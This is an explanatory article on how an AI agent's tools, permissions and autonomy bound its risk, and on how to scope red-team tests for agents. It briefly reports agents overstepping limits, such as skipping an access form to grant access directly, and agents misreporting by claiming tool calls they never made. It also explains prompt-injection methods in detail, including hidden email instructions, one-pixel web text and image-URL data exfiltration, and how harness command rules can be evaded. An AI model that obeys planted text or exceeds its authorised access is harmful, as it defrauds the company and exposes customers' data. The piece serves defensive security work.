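# How an AI agent's permissions and autonomy set its risk, and how to scope red-team tests to match

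## What an AI agent is and what a red-team test does

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that the model can take actions as well as write text. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as searching a mailbox, running a command or issuing a refund. A red-team test is an authorised attempt to make a system fail, using an adversary's methods within agreed limits. Agents need such tests because they can do damage directly. How much damage an agent can do depends on its agency (the range of actions its permissions and tools allow) and its autonomy (how far it chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding or approving them).

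The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The paper distinguishes agents from generative AI by what happens to the output. A generative system makes text, images or audio for a person to use, while an agentic system connects to other software and takes the next step itself.

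The worked example is an invented customer-support agent at an online retailer. It reads customer emails, looks up accounts, issues refunds of up to $200 each and sends replies. These are ordinary tasks for a model. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* includes account lookups and refunds for lost orders among its examples of tools.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a customer writes that a $60 order never arrived. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read on this turn. The context holds the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the four tools and a notice that new mail has come in. The model reads this and produces a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and gives its arguments. The call has no effect outside the model until the harness checks it and runs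 it. The harness then adds the result to the context, and the model reads the whole context again.

| Turn | What the model proposes | System that receives the call | What returns to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the new email | Mail server | The customer's text |
| 2 | Look up the sender's account | Customer database | Orders, address, past refunds |
| 3 | Refund $60 for the missing order | Payment system | A confirmation or a refusal |
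| 4 | Send a reply | Mail server | A confirmation |
| 5 | Nothing further | None | The loop ends |

OpenAI's guide describes the same exchange from the developer's side. The application sends the model a request with a list of tools, receives a tool call, executes code with the call's arguments, sends the output back, and gets either a final answer or more calls. The application runs the tools, but by default the model determines which ones to use and how many times. In one such runtime, described in *Agentao* (2026), the model may likewise propose an action, but the runtime determines whether and how to execute it. According to *SkVM* (2026), some harnesses supply a rich set of file and web-search tools, while others offer little more than reading, writing and running commands, and some can start further agents that work in parallel.

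Every call an agent makes runs under some account. When the agent issues a refund, the payment system receives a request with credentials attached and cannot detect that a language model chose the refund. Those credentials belong to an account set up for the agent or, in a careless installation, to an employee with far wider access. The payment system allows or refuses the request based on that account's permissions.

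### Where an instruction ends and a permission begins

The company could set its $200 refund limit in the system prompt or in the payment system. If the system prompt tells the agent never to refund more, the model will probably comply nearly always, but the instruction is only a request that sits in the context with the customer's email and everything else the agent has read. If the company instead sets the limit on the agent's account in the payment system, that system will refuse a call for $900, whatever led the model to propose it. The limit on the account is a permission, meaning what the surrounding systems will let the agent's account do, regardless of what the model decides.

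In the worked example, the payment system enforces the $200 limit. The refund policy (lost or damaged goods only) stays in the prompt, because a payment system cannot check whether a parcel arrived. Most real deployments will have both kinds of rule, and anyone assessing one needs to know which rules are enforced by a system and which are only in the prompt. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of security flaws in language-model applications, advises developers to have the systems that receive an agent's requests check each one against policy, instead of relying on the model to decide what is allowed.

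The harness can also enforce rules, though not always reliably. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes rules that allow a tool call, deny it or make the harness ask a person first. Instructions in the prompt affect what the model tries, but not what the harness allows. Rules about shell commands work by matching the command's text, so a rule that refuses commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code, misses the same upload if an extra option comes between "git" and "push". Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program, and recommends a sandbox (an isolated environment that restricts file and network access directly) where the restriction has to hold.

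The support agent's tools are narrower than a command line, so its harness has an easier job. One of OpenAI's tips for developers can narrow them further. If the application already has the order number, its code should supply that number, and the model should have no field for it. A refund tool built this way cannot pay out on somebody else's order, because the model cannot enter a different order number.

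### Attack and ordinary error

An agent can take a harmful action with or without an attacker involved. Attackers usually use prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow their instructions and is often hidden in material the agent reads. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI distinguishes two forms in its GPT-5.6 system card. In a direct injection, the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. In an indirect injection, the malicious instructions are in material that reaches the model through a tool. The support agent is highly exposed to indirect injection because anyone with its email address can put text into its context.

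*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to pay a bill that contains instructions to send money elsewhere. The attacker never talks to the agent and only has to place the text once. The paper also cites EchoLeak, a real vulnerability in which a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot retrieve confidential company information and send it out.

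The weakness is hard to remove because the model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reviews defences such as detecting injection attempts, marking which text is data, and training models to give instructions priority. According to the NCSC, all of them try to impose a distinction between instruction and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". The NCSC prefers to think of the model as a confusable deputy, a program with real authority that an outsider can trick into using that authority for the outsider's benefit.

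A permission does not necessarily stop this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a fictional government system that handles citizens' grievances and can refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees. An attachment contains a planted instruction to issue a refund. The instruction is passed on in a summary to another agent, which cannot tell that it did not come from an official. The system pays someone who is owed nothing, and a check on the refund limit does not catch the payment because the amount is within it. The support agent has the same problem with any false claim under $200.

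An agent can also cause harm through ordinary error, without an adversary. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) generates test scenarios from benign or ambiguous requests, where the harm comes from the agent's failure to reason about a complicated environment. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that might disable security updates to avoid reboots because its goal is to maximise a system's uptime. The support agent could confuse two customers with the same surname and refund the wrong one. In the payment system's records, that mistake would look much like a successful attack. OWASP treats error and attack together because the power the developer gave the agent makes the damage possible, regardless of why the model malfunctioned.

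### Likelihood and severity

Likelihood is how probable a harm is, and severity is how bad it is if it happens. Separating them is useful because different work affects each one. Most published progress on prompt injection concerns likelihood.

Models are getting better at resisting prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that on one benchmark in July 2026, attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to that date on an external benchmark of indirect injection. The number of attempts also matters. A single attempt against Sol worked only 3.1% of the time, but an attacker who can send one email to a support address can generally send fifteen. These percentages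 don't measure the chance of a real breach. TechRepublic makes that point about OpenAI's own test figures, and it applies to any benchmark, because a company's exposure also depends on who attacks it and what they can reach.

Suppose the company replaces Sol with Opus 5. On that benchmark, the attacker's success rate falls tenfold. One fraudulent refund can still cost up to $200, because the payment system, not the model, sets that limit. The NCSC, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, says that designers should work on both the risk and the impact, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

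Financial loss is also the easy part of severity to measure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns against relying on the database definition of "reversible", because people have still read a recalled email and received a reversed refund. If the support agent sends one customer's home address to another, no later action can undo the disclosure.

### What the testers agree beforehand

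The paperwork for red-team tests of agents comes from older security testing. The test scope states in writing what the testers may attack, by what means, and what counts as a finding. It is part of a larger document, the rules of engagement. NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines these as detailed guidelines and constraints, set before the test starts, that give the team authority to carry out defined activities without asking again. Without that authority, many of the same acts would be an intrusion.

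Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008), in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, supply a template for the document that is still serviceable. Its entry for scope asks for "test boundaries in terms of actions and expected outcomes". Other entries cover:

- the people involved, the schedule and the places from which testers may work
- the target systems, with an "exclude list" of systems that nobody may test
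- allowed and forbidden activities, including whether testers may create or change files and what they must do with those files afterwards
- criteria for halting the test, and a process for resuming it
- the handling of test data, which is sensitive because it amounts to a list of exploitable weaknesses
- signatures, at a minimum from the leader of the test team and the organisation's senior management

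For the support agent, the scope might let testers send emails from invented customers, put real customers' records on the exclude list, and count any refund that company policy does not allow as a finding. These entries should follow from the agent's permissions and autonomy. The 2008 template identifies targets by network address, operating system and application, which suits a server. An agent is also exposed through any text that outsiders can get it to read, so the scope has to name the channels that text can arrive through too.

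### Judging actions instead of answers

Testers can check a chatbot by reading what it wrote, but with an agent they also need to check what it did. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that an agent can answer politely while sending data out through a tool call, and a test that looks only for harmful text will miss this. Similarly, the support agent might write a courteous email declining a refund that it had already issued two turns earlier.

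An agent's final answer can also look fine when its actions were wrong. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) lists failures that the final answer does not reveal, including claiming to have used a tool without calling it, skipping a mandatory call and making calls in the wrong order. For example, an agent could promise a customer a refund but never send the request to the payment system. Testers therefore need to check the record of tool calls, and preferably the receiving systems too.

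Someone who inspects an agent's calls one at a time can miss harm even when the list of calls is complete. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a test must cover whole sequences of actions, since steps that each look harmless may add up to harm. For example, the support agent is permitted to look up accounts and send emails, but it causes a data breach if it looks up one customer's account and emails the contents to another customer.

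Zhu and Yang provide some experimental evidence for watching the sequence of an agent's tool calls. Their method, TrajRed, scores an attack by how far it moves the agent along a known series of malicious calls, even if the attack ultimately fails, and uses that score to write better attacks. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work. In the tasks involving Slack, a workplace messaging service, TrajRed's attacks succeeded 77.1% of the time, against 58.3% for the strongest other automatic method tested. The environment was simulated and the attackers knew in advance which series of calls they wanted, so these rates are weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed in any particular deployment. The gap between the two methods is more useful, because it indicates that a tester who records only whether each attack finally succeeded discards information that would have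 exposed more weaknesses.

Agents can behave differently from run to run and can keep information between runs. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* lists non-deterministic, multi-step execution and persistent state among the features that make agents harder to test. The same attack email may fail once and work later because an early step went differently or because the agent had stored something in the meantime, so a single attempt per attack is a weak test. But each successful attempt on a live support agent pays out real money, a cost that chatbot testers seldom face. Testing on a duplicate of the production system, as Scarfone and colleagues recommended in 2008, can avoid these payouts.

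## Agency, autonomy, capability and permission

The support agent's agency covers reading mail, looking up accounts, refunding up to $200 at a time and sending replies. No employee approves a refund or a reply before it goes out, so the agent's autonomy is high. Its capability is what the underlying model could do if nothing stopped it, which probably includes writing a convincing phishing email and picking the most valuable customers out of ten thousand records.

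An agent's agency is the overlap, F ∩ P, between the actions its tools can request (F, for functionality) and the actions the receiving systems will accept from it (P, for permission). Suppose the agent's login to the payment system allows changes to a customer's bank details, but none of its tools can request them. The action is in P but not in F, so the agent cannot take it. If a developer swapped in a more general payment tool that could request the change, the agent would be able to make it with no change to its permissions.

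Autonomy concerns which actions in that overlap the agent takes without a person's decision. If the company required an employee to approve every refund over $50, the agent would have less autonomy but the same tools and account.

### Amazon's two definitions

*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a November 2025 post from Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines agency as the scope of actions a system is "permitted and enabled to take". Those two verbs match P and F. It defines autonomy as the degree to which the system decides and acts without human intervention, including when it operates, how it chooses between available actions and whether it needs approval. AWS prescribes different controls for each, with boundaries and permission systems for agency, and oversight and behavioural controls for autonomy.

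The post's examples then blur the distinction between agency and autonomy. It describes an agent that follows a human-defined workflow as having no agency, and one that "can self-determine how to accomplish a human-defined goal" as having full agency. But deciding how to reach a goal means choosing between available actions, which AWS has assigned to autonomy. An agent that plans freely but can only read a calendar has little agency by the post's definition and full agency by its example. AWS recognises that either quantity can be high while the other is low, although both increase together across its four classes of agent.

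Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, separate agency and autonomy more consistently. They treat autonomy as a design decision, the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. In their example, an agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching has low agency and high autonomy. They also describe one agent, with a fixed model and fixed tools (a web browser, code execution, document writing), at five levels of autonomy. These range from the lowest, where the user plans a research project and the agent offers search queries, to the highest, where the user only observes.

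Risk assessors should note that a "user" in their definition can be another AI agent. An agent that must get a second agent's approval therefore counts as less autonomous, even though no person has reviewed anything.

### OWASP's three root causes

OWASP uses "excessive agency" for the weakness that lets a model's bad output turn into a harmful action. It gives three root causes, of which the first two correspond to F and P and the third is autonomy. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list keeps all three.

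| Root cause | OWASP's example | Remedy | A similar fault in the support agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | A tool chosen for reading documents can also change and delete them | Use a tool with only the needed functions, and remove tools no longer in use | The refund tool can also close accounts |
| Excessive permissions | A tool meant to read a database logs in with rights to insert, update and delete | Cut the login's rights to reading | The agent uses a manager's payment login, which has no $200 limit |
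| Excessive autonomy | A tool deletes a user's documents without asking | Require a person to approve high-impact actions | The agent refunds to a new bank card and no employee checks |

OWASP applies all three remedies to one case. An assistant summarises a user's incoming email, using a tool that can also send messages. A malicious email makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could choose a tool that only reads mail, have the assistant log in to the mail service with read-only rights, or require the user to press "send" on every message.

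Each of these would stop the attack as described, but they are not equally dependable. Removing a function works only if the agent has no other route to the same action. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* gives a practitioner's account of an assistant built to file requests for access to company systems. During a test with no attacker involved, someone mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request form and tried the interface that grants access directly. A read-only login would work in such a case whichever route the agent found, because the receiving system would refuse the action. The third remedy depends on the user reading each message before sending it.

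Models also use surplus functions in ordinary work. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of whether models stay within the privileges a task needs, found that models from several families tended to pick more powerful tools than necessary, even without an adversary involved. They tended to choose tools with fewer required arguments, even when the values for the additional arguments were available in the context. When asked to act on several items, they chose a tool that covers many resources at once, although calling a narrower one repeatedly would have worked.

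Many companies seem to be giving AI agents more autonomy faster than they define permissions. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 70% now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. When asked for their two main controls, only about a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least chosen option.

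### The same permissions with a different model

Permission depends on the setting, even when capability stays the same. *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, points out that a machine able to run a warehouse unsupervised has the same abilities in a care home, but should not be allowed to work unsupervised there.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, compare agents with employees, who may be able to do a task and still need a manager's approval. They describe two systems deployed at ExxonMobil, where they work, that the company allows to do less than the technology could. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could run the whole job from a stated goal, but a person supervises it and approves consequential repairs, because a bad repair can corrupt data that other systems use. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000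 field reports a year. It could execute tasks but only gives advice, because a wrong equipment choice cannot be undone once the equipment is down a well. Zheng and colleagues add that capability has to be judged on the assembled system. In the data-repair case, each component agent rated one level lower than the whole.

If the retailer replaces the support agent's model with a stronger one and changes nothing else, F and P stay the same, but the risk changes and can go up or down. The stronger model should less often confuse customers who share a surname, but it can also complete harmful tasks that the old one would have failed. Suppose a planted instruction tells the agent to list every customer who bought jewellery last year. The database permits all the necessary lookups with either model, but a weak model might lose track after a dozen, while a strong one would complete the list.

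*SEAM* (2026) indicates that how often an agent causes harm can depend heavily on its model. It tested computer-use agents on tasks where continuing the work causes harm. The open-weight and flagship models caused the harm in 70.9–91.6% of tasks when they acted without a reasoning step, and in 17.5–51.9% with one. Five configurations of proprietary models caused it in at most 3.6% of tasks, but they also left much of the harmless work undone.

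Lack of ability does not explain the high rates of harmful actions. The models with those rates completed at least 91.8% of matched harmless tasks, and adding one sentence describing the hazard to the user's instruction cut harmful actions to between 1.1% and 22.0% for every general model. Replacing a model therefore changes both what the agent can do and what it tends to do, and a capability benchmark mainly measures what it can do.

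Developers can also offset the safety gain from a better model by giving it more autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes a public-sector system that sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the right department. In the original design, an expert confirmed every dispatch. As the classifier became more accurate, the developers limited expert review to items on which it had low confidence. The system's agency stayed the same, but its autonomy increased as its capability improved. That may well have been the right decision when the risk was misdirected mail, but anyone who assessed the system before the change would need to reassess it.

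Restricting an agent's tools gives a guarantee that does not depend on the model. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) tested this with 100 simulated tools and, in place of a language model, a scripted policy that follows a planted instruction whenever the tool named in the instruction is visible. If hiding the tool stops the attack even on this policy, it will stop the same attack on any model, because no model can call a tool it has not been given. The argument is sound, but it covers only tools the agent can do without. The support agent needs its refund tool, so this defence does not stop a false claim for $150.

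### Four test cases

The definitions are easy to apply to the support agent, which has moderate agency and acts alone. Less typical systems test them harder.

| System | Agency | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline that ends in a bank transfer | One action, costly to undo | No choice of steps, but no approval either |
| Free-roaming research agent with no tool that changes anything | Reading only | High |
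| Agent whose only tool is a command shell | Nearly everything its account permits | Unknown until someone checks for approvals |
| Agent with wide permissions that needs approval for every step | Wide | Low, provided the approvals are real |

In the pipeline, a model reads an invoice and extracts the account number and the amount, and ordinary code then sends the money. A forged invoice could make the pipeline pay a thief, because the model supplies both values. Some definitions would still not count the pipeline as an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote Anthropic's description of agents as systems in which models direct their own processes and tool use, which this model does not do. AWS's illustration would also give it no agency, because people fixed the workflow. Judged by its permitted actions, however, the pipeline has narrow agency that includes one severe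 action. Safin and Balta put payments at the top of their agency scale because they consider them hard to reverse, whoever authorised them. The pipeline's autonomy is mixed, because people chose the sequence in advance but nobody approves the individual payment. An assessor should record both facts.

The research agent resembles what Safin and Balta call the autonomous monitor, which continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. They consider it viable even under strict compliance rules because it cannot alter any official record. That is reasonable, but any claim that such an agent is "read-only" needs checking, because posting to a dashboard is already a small write. Fetching a web page also sends the page's address to an outside server, so an agent that reads confidential files and can open any address could leak a secret by putting it in the address.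 People also act on briefings, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a system without decision rights may still influence the person who holds them.

Tool count understates the reach of the command-shell agent, which has the fewest tools of the four. A shell accepts any command, so F includes almost everything a computer can do and F ∩ P is nearly all of P. OWASP advises developers to avoid such open-ended tools. If an application only needs to write a file, a tool that does nothing else is safer than a shell command. If the agent needs a shell, the account and the sandbox have to limit what it can do. Capability also matters more here than in the other cases, because the model composes its own actions instead of choosing from a short list.

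The fourth agent is close to what Safin and Balta call a supertool, which carries out powerful operations when a person triggers each one. Approval makes a harmful action less likely but no less severe. If a tired employee approves the wrong transfer, the full amount still leaves the account. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists what reviewers need, including adequate information, time and a practical ability to refuse, and concludes that routine approval without scrutiny gives limited protection. The approval must also come from outside the agent because, as Biometric Update points out, a record of approval means nothing if the agent can click the button itself.

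### Where the words change meaning

"Capability" is the most likely of the four terms to mislead. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) uses the word in its older computer-security sense, for a grant that names a resource, an allowed operation, limits and an expiry date. Such a grant is a permission, which other authors contrast with capability. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses the word for kinds of action, such as executing code. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent's technical capability includes its tools and credentials as well as its model. An instruction to "limit the agent's capabilities" could therefore mean choosing a weaker model, hiding a tool or revoking a password.

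The last of those papers also separates technical capability from authority, meaning what the agent's principal has authorised. In its example, a research agent could construct a valid order to a stockbroker but isn't authorised to place orders. Whether the order goes through depends on whether some system enforces that restriction. If the restriction exists only in a policy document, the agent lacks the authority to trade but still has full permission, meaning that the broker's system will accept its orders.

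The meaning of "agency" varies just as much. OWASP includes autonomy as a cause of excessive agency. Google's guidance for app makers, Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, summarises the same flaw as overly broad permissions, though it also recommends human approval. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses "agency" to cover autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

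The term "autonomy" often covers permission too. *Agentao*, the runtime that decides whether to execute a model's proposed actions, labels its permission modes "coarse autonomy levels". Switching from its read-only mode to the mode that allows file edits changes the agent's agency, meaning what it can affect, and also lets it make those edits unprompted. Zheng and colleagues' scale of "allowed autonomy" is similar. Its second level permits only advice and its third permits supervised action, so moving up one level gives the agent both new powers and a new form of supervision. A later AWS description of the company's matrix mentions only a system's "autonomy level".

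Reducing agents with these mixtures to one number gives misleading results. Safin and Balta rate agency and autonomy from 1 to 5 each and do not add the ratings. If a company added them, the legislation monitor would score 8 (agency 3, autonomy 5) and the supertool 6 (agency 5, autonomy 1). The system that can only read would look riskier than the one that can change official records. The total would also hide which control needs attention, since the monitor depends on limits to what it can read and send, and the supertool depends on the person who triggers each step. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* avoids this by giving each system a profile that rates each property separately. For the support agent, a tester could at least use a profile to decide whether to begin with the payment account's limits or with the employees who are supposed to check refunds.

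## How permissions set the worst harm an agent can do

The reason to examine an agent's permissions before anything else is a short argument:

1. An agent will sometimes act wrongly, through error or manipulation.
2. When it does, it can use any permission it holds.
3. Its permissions therefore limit the worst harm it can do.

If this is right, the retailer can check what the payment system, the customer database and the mail server would accept from the support agent's account and plan for the worst of it, without having to predict which email will fool the agent. The three steps address only how severe the harm could be, not how likely it is. An agent with dangerous permissions might run for years without hurting anyone.

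### Why an agent will sometimes act wrongly

Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list for language-model applications, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that three years ago prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, a database attack that careful programming largely prevents. He says the common view now is that prompt injection is unavoidable. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security blogger's post, complains that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still say it can be fixed.

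The argument works even if they are partly right, because small chances accumulate. On the benchmark described earlier, an attacker with fifteen attempts had a 2.0% chance against Claude Opus 5. A public support address can easily attract fifty people trying to get money they aren't owed. If each independently had a 2.0% chance, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. This figure is only an illustration, because real attackers copy each other and a deployment differs from a benchmark.

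A model that resisted every injection would still make mistakes. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's review of the latest list, describes a hypothetical coding assistant that files a ticket for anything that looks broken. The assistant reports a critical vulnerability that does not exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. The harm is limited to lost time because the assistant can only file tickets. With write access to the live system, it might have changed that system to fix the nonexistent vulnerability.

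### Why any permission can come into play

A system that receives a request checks which account sent it but cannot judge the reason for it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies illustrate this with an agent that installs software patches. Its owner gives it broad write access to the file system because patches can change many files. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The insider does not belong to the privileged IT group, but the request to delete the logs comes from the agent's account, which has the necessary rights.

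The patching agent had a valid credential throughout. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may get an agent into a system without establishing which specific actions anyone has authorised, so security teams also need to verify on whose behalf the agent is acting.

An agent can use a permission only if it also has a tool that can request the action, as the previous section explained. The agencies add that some installations check permissions only when the agent starts, then keep relying on the stored answer. If the company withdraws a permission at noon, an agent that started at nine may still be able to use it. An assessor therefore has to find out what the receiving systems would accept now, which may differ from what the configuration file lists.

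An estimate of the worst harm an agent can do should cover all its permissions, even though a careful model leaves most of them unused on ordinary days. Counting on the model's good habits would make it an estimate of how likely harm is. Those habits may also change, because the retailer can replace the model in an afternoon and an attacker will try to make it act in ways it normally wouldn't.

### The six agencies on privilege

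The six national cyber agencies wrote in their May 2026 guidance that the privileges an organisation assigns to agents "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". The words "can introduce" make this defensible, because privileges do determine how much damage an agent can do. But the actual risk also depends on what the agent reads. Two agents with identical privileges pose different risks if one reads only the company's own documents and the other reads mail from strangers.

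The agencies' main example is an agent that handles procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors. It goes wrong in stages:

- To avoid friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories. It reviews these permissions only once, at deployment.
- Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions.
- An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges.
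- The attacker modifies contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because the actions come from a trusted account.

The example is invented, so it is not evidence that such attacks are common, but it is useful because the compromised tool was low-risk on its own. If the organisation had let the agent draft contract changes and payment requests but not approve them, the attacker would have had the same chance of compromising the tool, and the attack would have produced only drafts.

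A second scenario in the guidance is closer to the support agent. An organisation uses an agent to sort support tickets and look up accounts, and connects a third-party scheduling component to it without properly reviewing privileges. An attacker compromises the component. Because the agent relies on stored authorisation decisions, the attacker can call sensitive account-management functions that should have required a fresh check each time. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, gaining access that the original agent was never granted.

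The agencies conclude that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They suggest expanding access and autonomy in phases, and withdrawing them after failures. The support agent's tasks are probably already too sensitive, since it reads home addresses and pays out money. Many companies will deploy agents like it anyway, and they need to know which of the agent's permissions are dangerous.

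### Grading the support agent's permissions

Permissions can be grouped by the actions they allow. Most of what an agent can do to a company's systems is some form of reading, changing, sending, spending or deleting.

| Action | What the support agent can do | Worst direct result | Can the retailer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Look up any customer's account | Private data enters the context | Nothing to undo until the data leaves |
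| Change | Nothing at present; a tool for editing delivery addresses would add this | Parcels go to a thief | Yes, until the parcels ship |
| Send | Email any address | Customers' private data reaches a stranger | No |
| Spend | Refund up to $200 at a time | Repeated fraudulent refunds | Sometimes, if the bank can recover the money |
| Delete | Nothing at present; a tool for closing accounts would add this | Loss of order histories | Yes, if a recent backup exists |

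Types of permission have no fixed order of severity. Disclosing a customer's address can be worse than deleting their account, because a retailer with last night's backup can restore the account within hours but can't make a stranger forget the address. Severity depends mostly on whether the company still controls the affected data or money after the agent has acted. Backups, payment delays and recycle bins all lower severity without changing the agent, so an assessor needs to look at those too.

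Quantity matters as much as the verb. The payment system limits each refund to $200, but nothing in the setup so far limits the number of refunds. An attacker who found an email that worked could send it 500 times and collect $100,000. If the retailer added a daily limit D on the account's total refunds, the worst loss before anyone noticed would be

loss ≤ D × t,

where t is the number of days the fraud goes unnoticed. With D at $2,000 and three days to notice, the retailer loses at most $6,000. The limit per refund has almost disappeared from the calculation. It still helps against a single confused refund, but a company that quotes it as its maximum exposure has made a mistake.

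Read permissions work the same way. The support agent can look up any customer, so the most it can disclose is the entire customer database. If it could look up only the account of the email's verified sender, the most it could disclose in response to one message would be that sender's own record. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, told ReversingLabs that "you've turned a breach into a log entry" when a fooled agent can reach only one record.

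An agent can run up costs even without access to a payment account. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security, also quoted by ReversingLabs, points out that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, including repeated model calls and queries to outside services. A hostile email that kept the support agent looking up accounts all night would run up a bill even if the agent issued no refunds. Cohen's remedies include budgets for each user and session, and limits on steps and tool calls. These limits are also permissions, although companies tend to treat them as cost control.

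### How a read-only agent leaks data

Suppose the retailer removes the refund and email tools as a precaution. The agent now only reads customers' messages, looks up their accounts and writes a summary that employees see on an internal web page. According to the table above, the worst it can do directly is bring private data into its context, which looks harmless.

The agent can still leak that data by hiding it in a web address, as in the previous section, but this time it does not need to open a page. An attacker sends an email asking the agent to include a small image in its summary, with the customer's home address in the image's web address. When an employee opens the summary, their browser automatically requests the image from the attacker's server, and that request includes the home address. The leak works even though the agent has no permission to send anything.

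According to Invicti, OWASP's 2026 list now explicitly covers this route, in which software that displays a model's output automatically fetches outside resources named in that output. Respan (2026), a vendor's guide to the same list, includes tool-call arguments, logs and response timing among the channels that OWASP considers capable of disclosing data.

The permission argument still holds, but people often apply it only to the agent's database account, which is what "read-only" describes. The limit on harm depends on everything the surrounding systems will do with the agent's output, which here includes the browser loading images from any site. If the retailer blocked outside images on the summary page, this particular leak would stop.

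### Willison's lethal trifecta

The image attack needed three ingredients, and the programmer Simon Willison has made that combination famous. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that an attacker can steal data from an agent that has all of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model
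- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

This kind of theft requires untrusted content to supply the instruction, private data to steal, and an outside channel to send the data through. Grading permissions one at a time can therefore mislead. An agent that can look up accounts but cannot send data outside discloses nothing, and neither does one that can email anyone but has no access to private data. An agent that has both permissions and reads messages from strangers could leak the whole database.

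A demonstration on Google's Antigravity, a programming environment with a built-in agent, used these same ingredients. In *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes how the security firm PromptArmor published a malicious integration guide as a web page, with the attack in type one pixel high. The attack text caused Google's Gemini model to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace. The agent then sent them out by opening a malicious site in a browser. A programmer would expect such an agent to read project files and open web pages. The demonstration had no known victim.

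The support agent has the full trifecta. It reads strangers' emails, looks up accounts and sends replies. Each removal would cost the retailer something:

| Remove | What the support agent becomes |
|---|---|
| Private data | A service that answers general questions and cannot find an order |
| Untrusted content | An agent that never reads customers' emails, so hardly a support agent |
| Outside communication | An assistant that drafts replies for employees to send |

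In *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents anytime soon?*, Bowley argues that people underestimate how far the trifecta restricts what agents can do. His examples of private data include invoices and HR files, and his examples of untrusted input include supplier documents and customers' emails. It is hard to think of an office job that avoids both. Willison can still be right about the danger, but if nearly every useful business agent has all three ingredients, an assessor needs other ways to decide which ones to worry about most, such as how many records each can read.

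The trifecta also covers only theft of data. A false refund claim takes money without any private data leaving the company.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widened the idea a few months later. Its example is Email-Bot, an assistant that reads new mail from various senders, searches the existing inbox for context and sends replies. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a summary of Meta's post, gives the rule itself. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

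- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

"Change state" means altering anything outside the conversation, such as a file or an order, so property C covers purchases and deletions as well as leaks. The technical notes in samsen-knowledge's *Agents Rule of Two* require human approval for any agent that needs all three properties. Under this rule, the retailer cannot let the support agent run alone. mbgsec welcomed the rule as a sign that hard boundaries were becoming popular.

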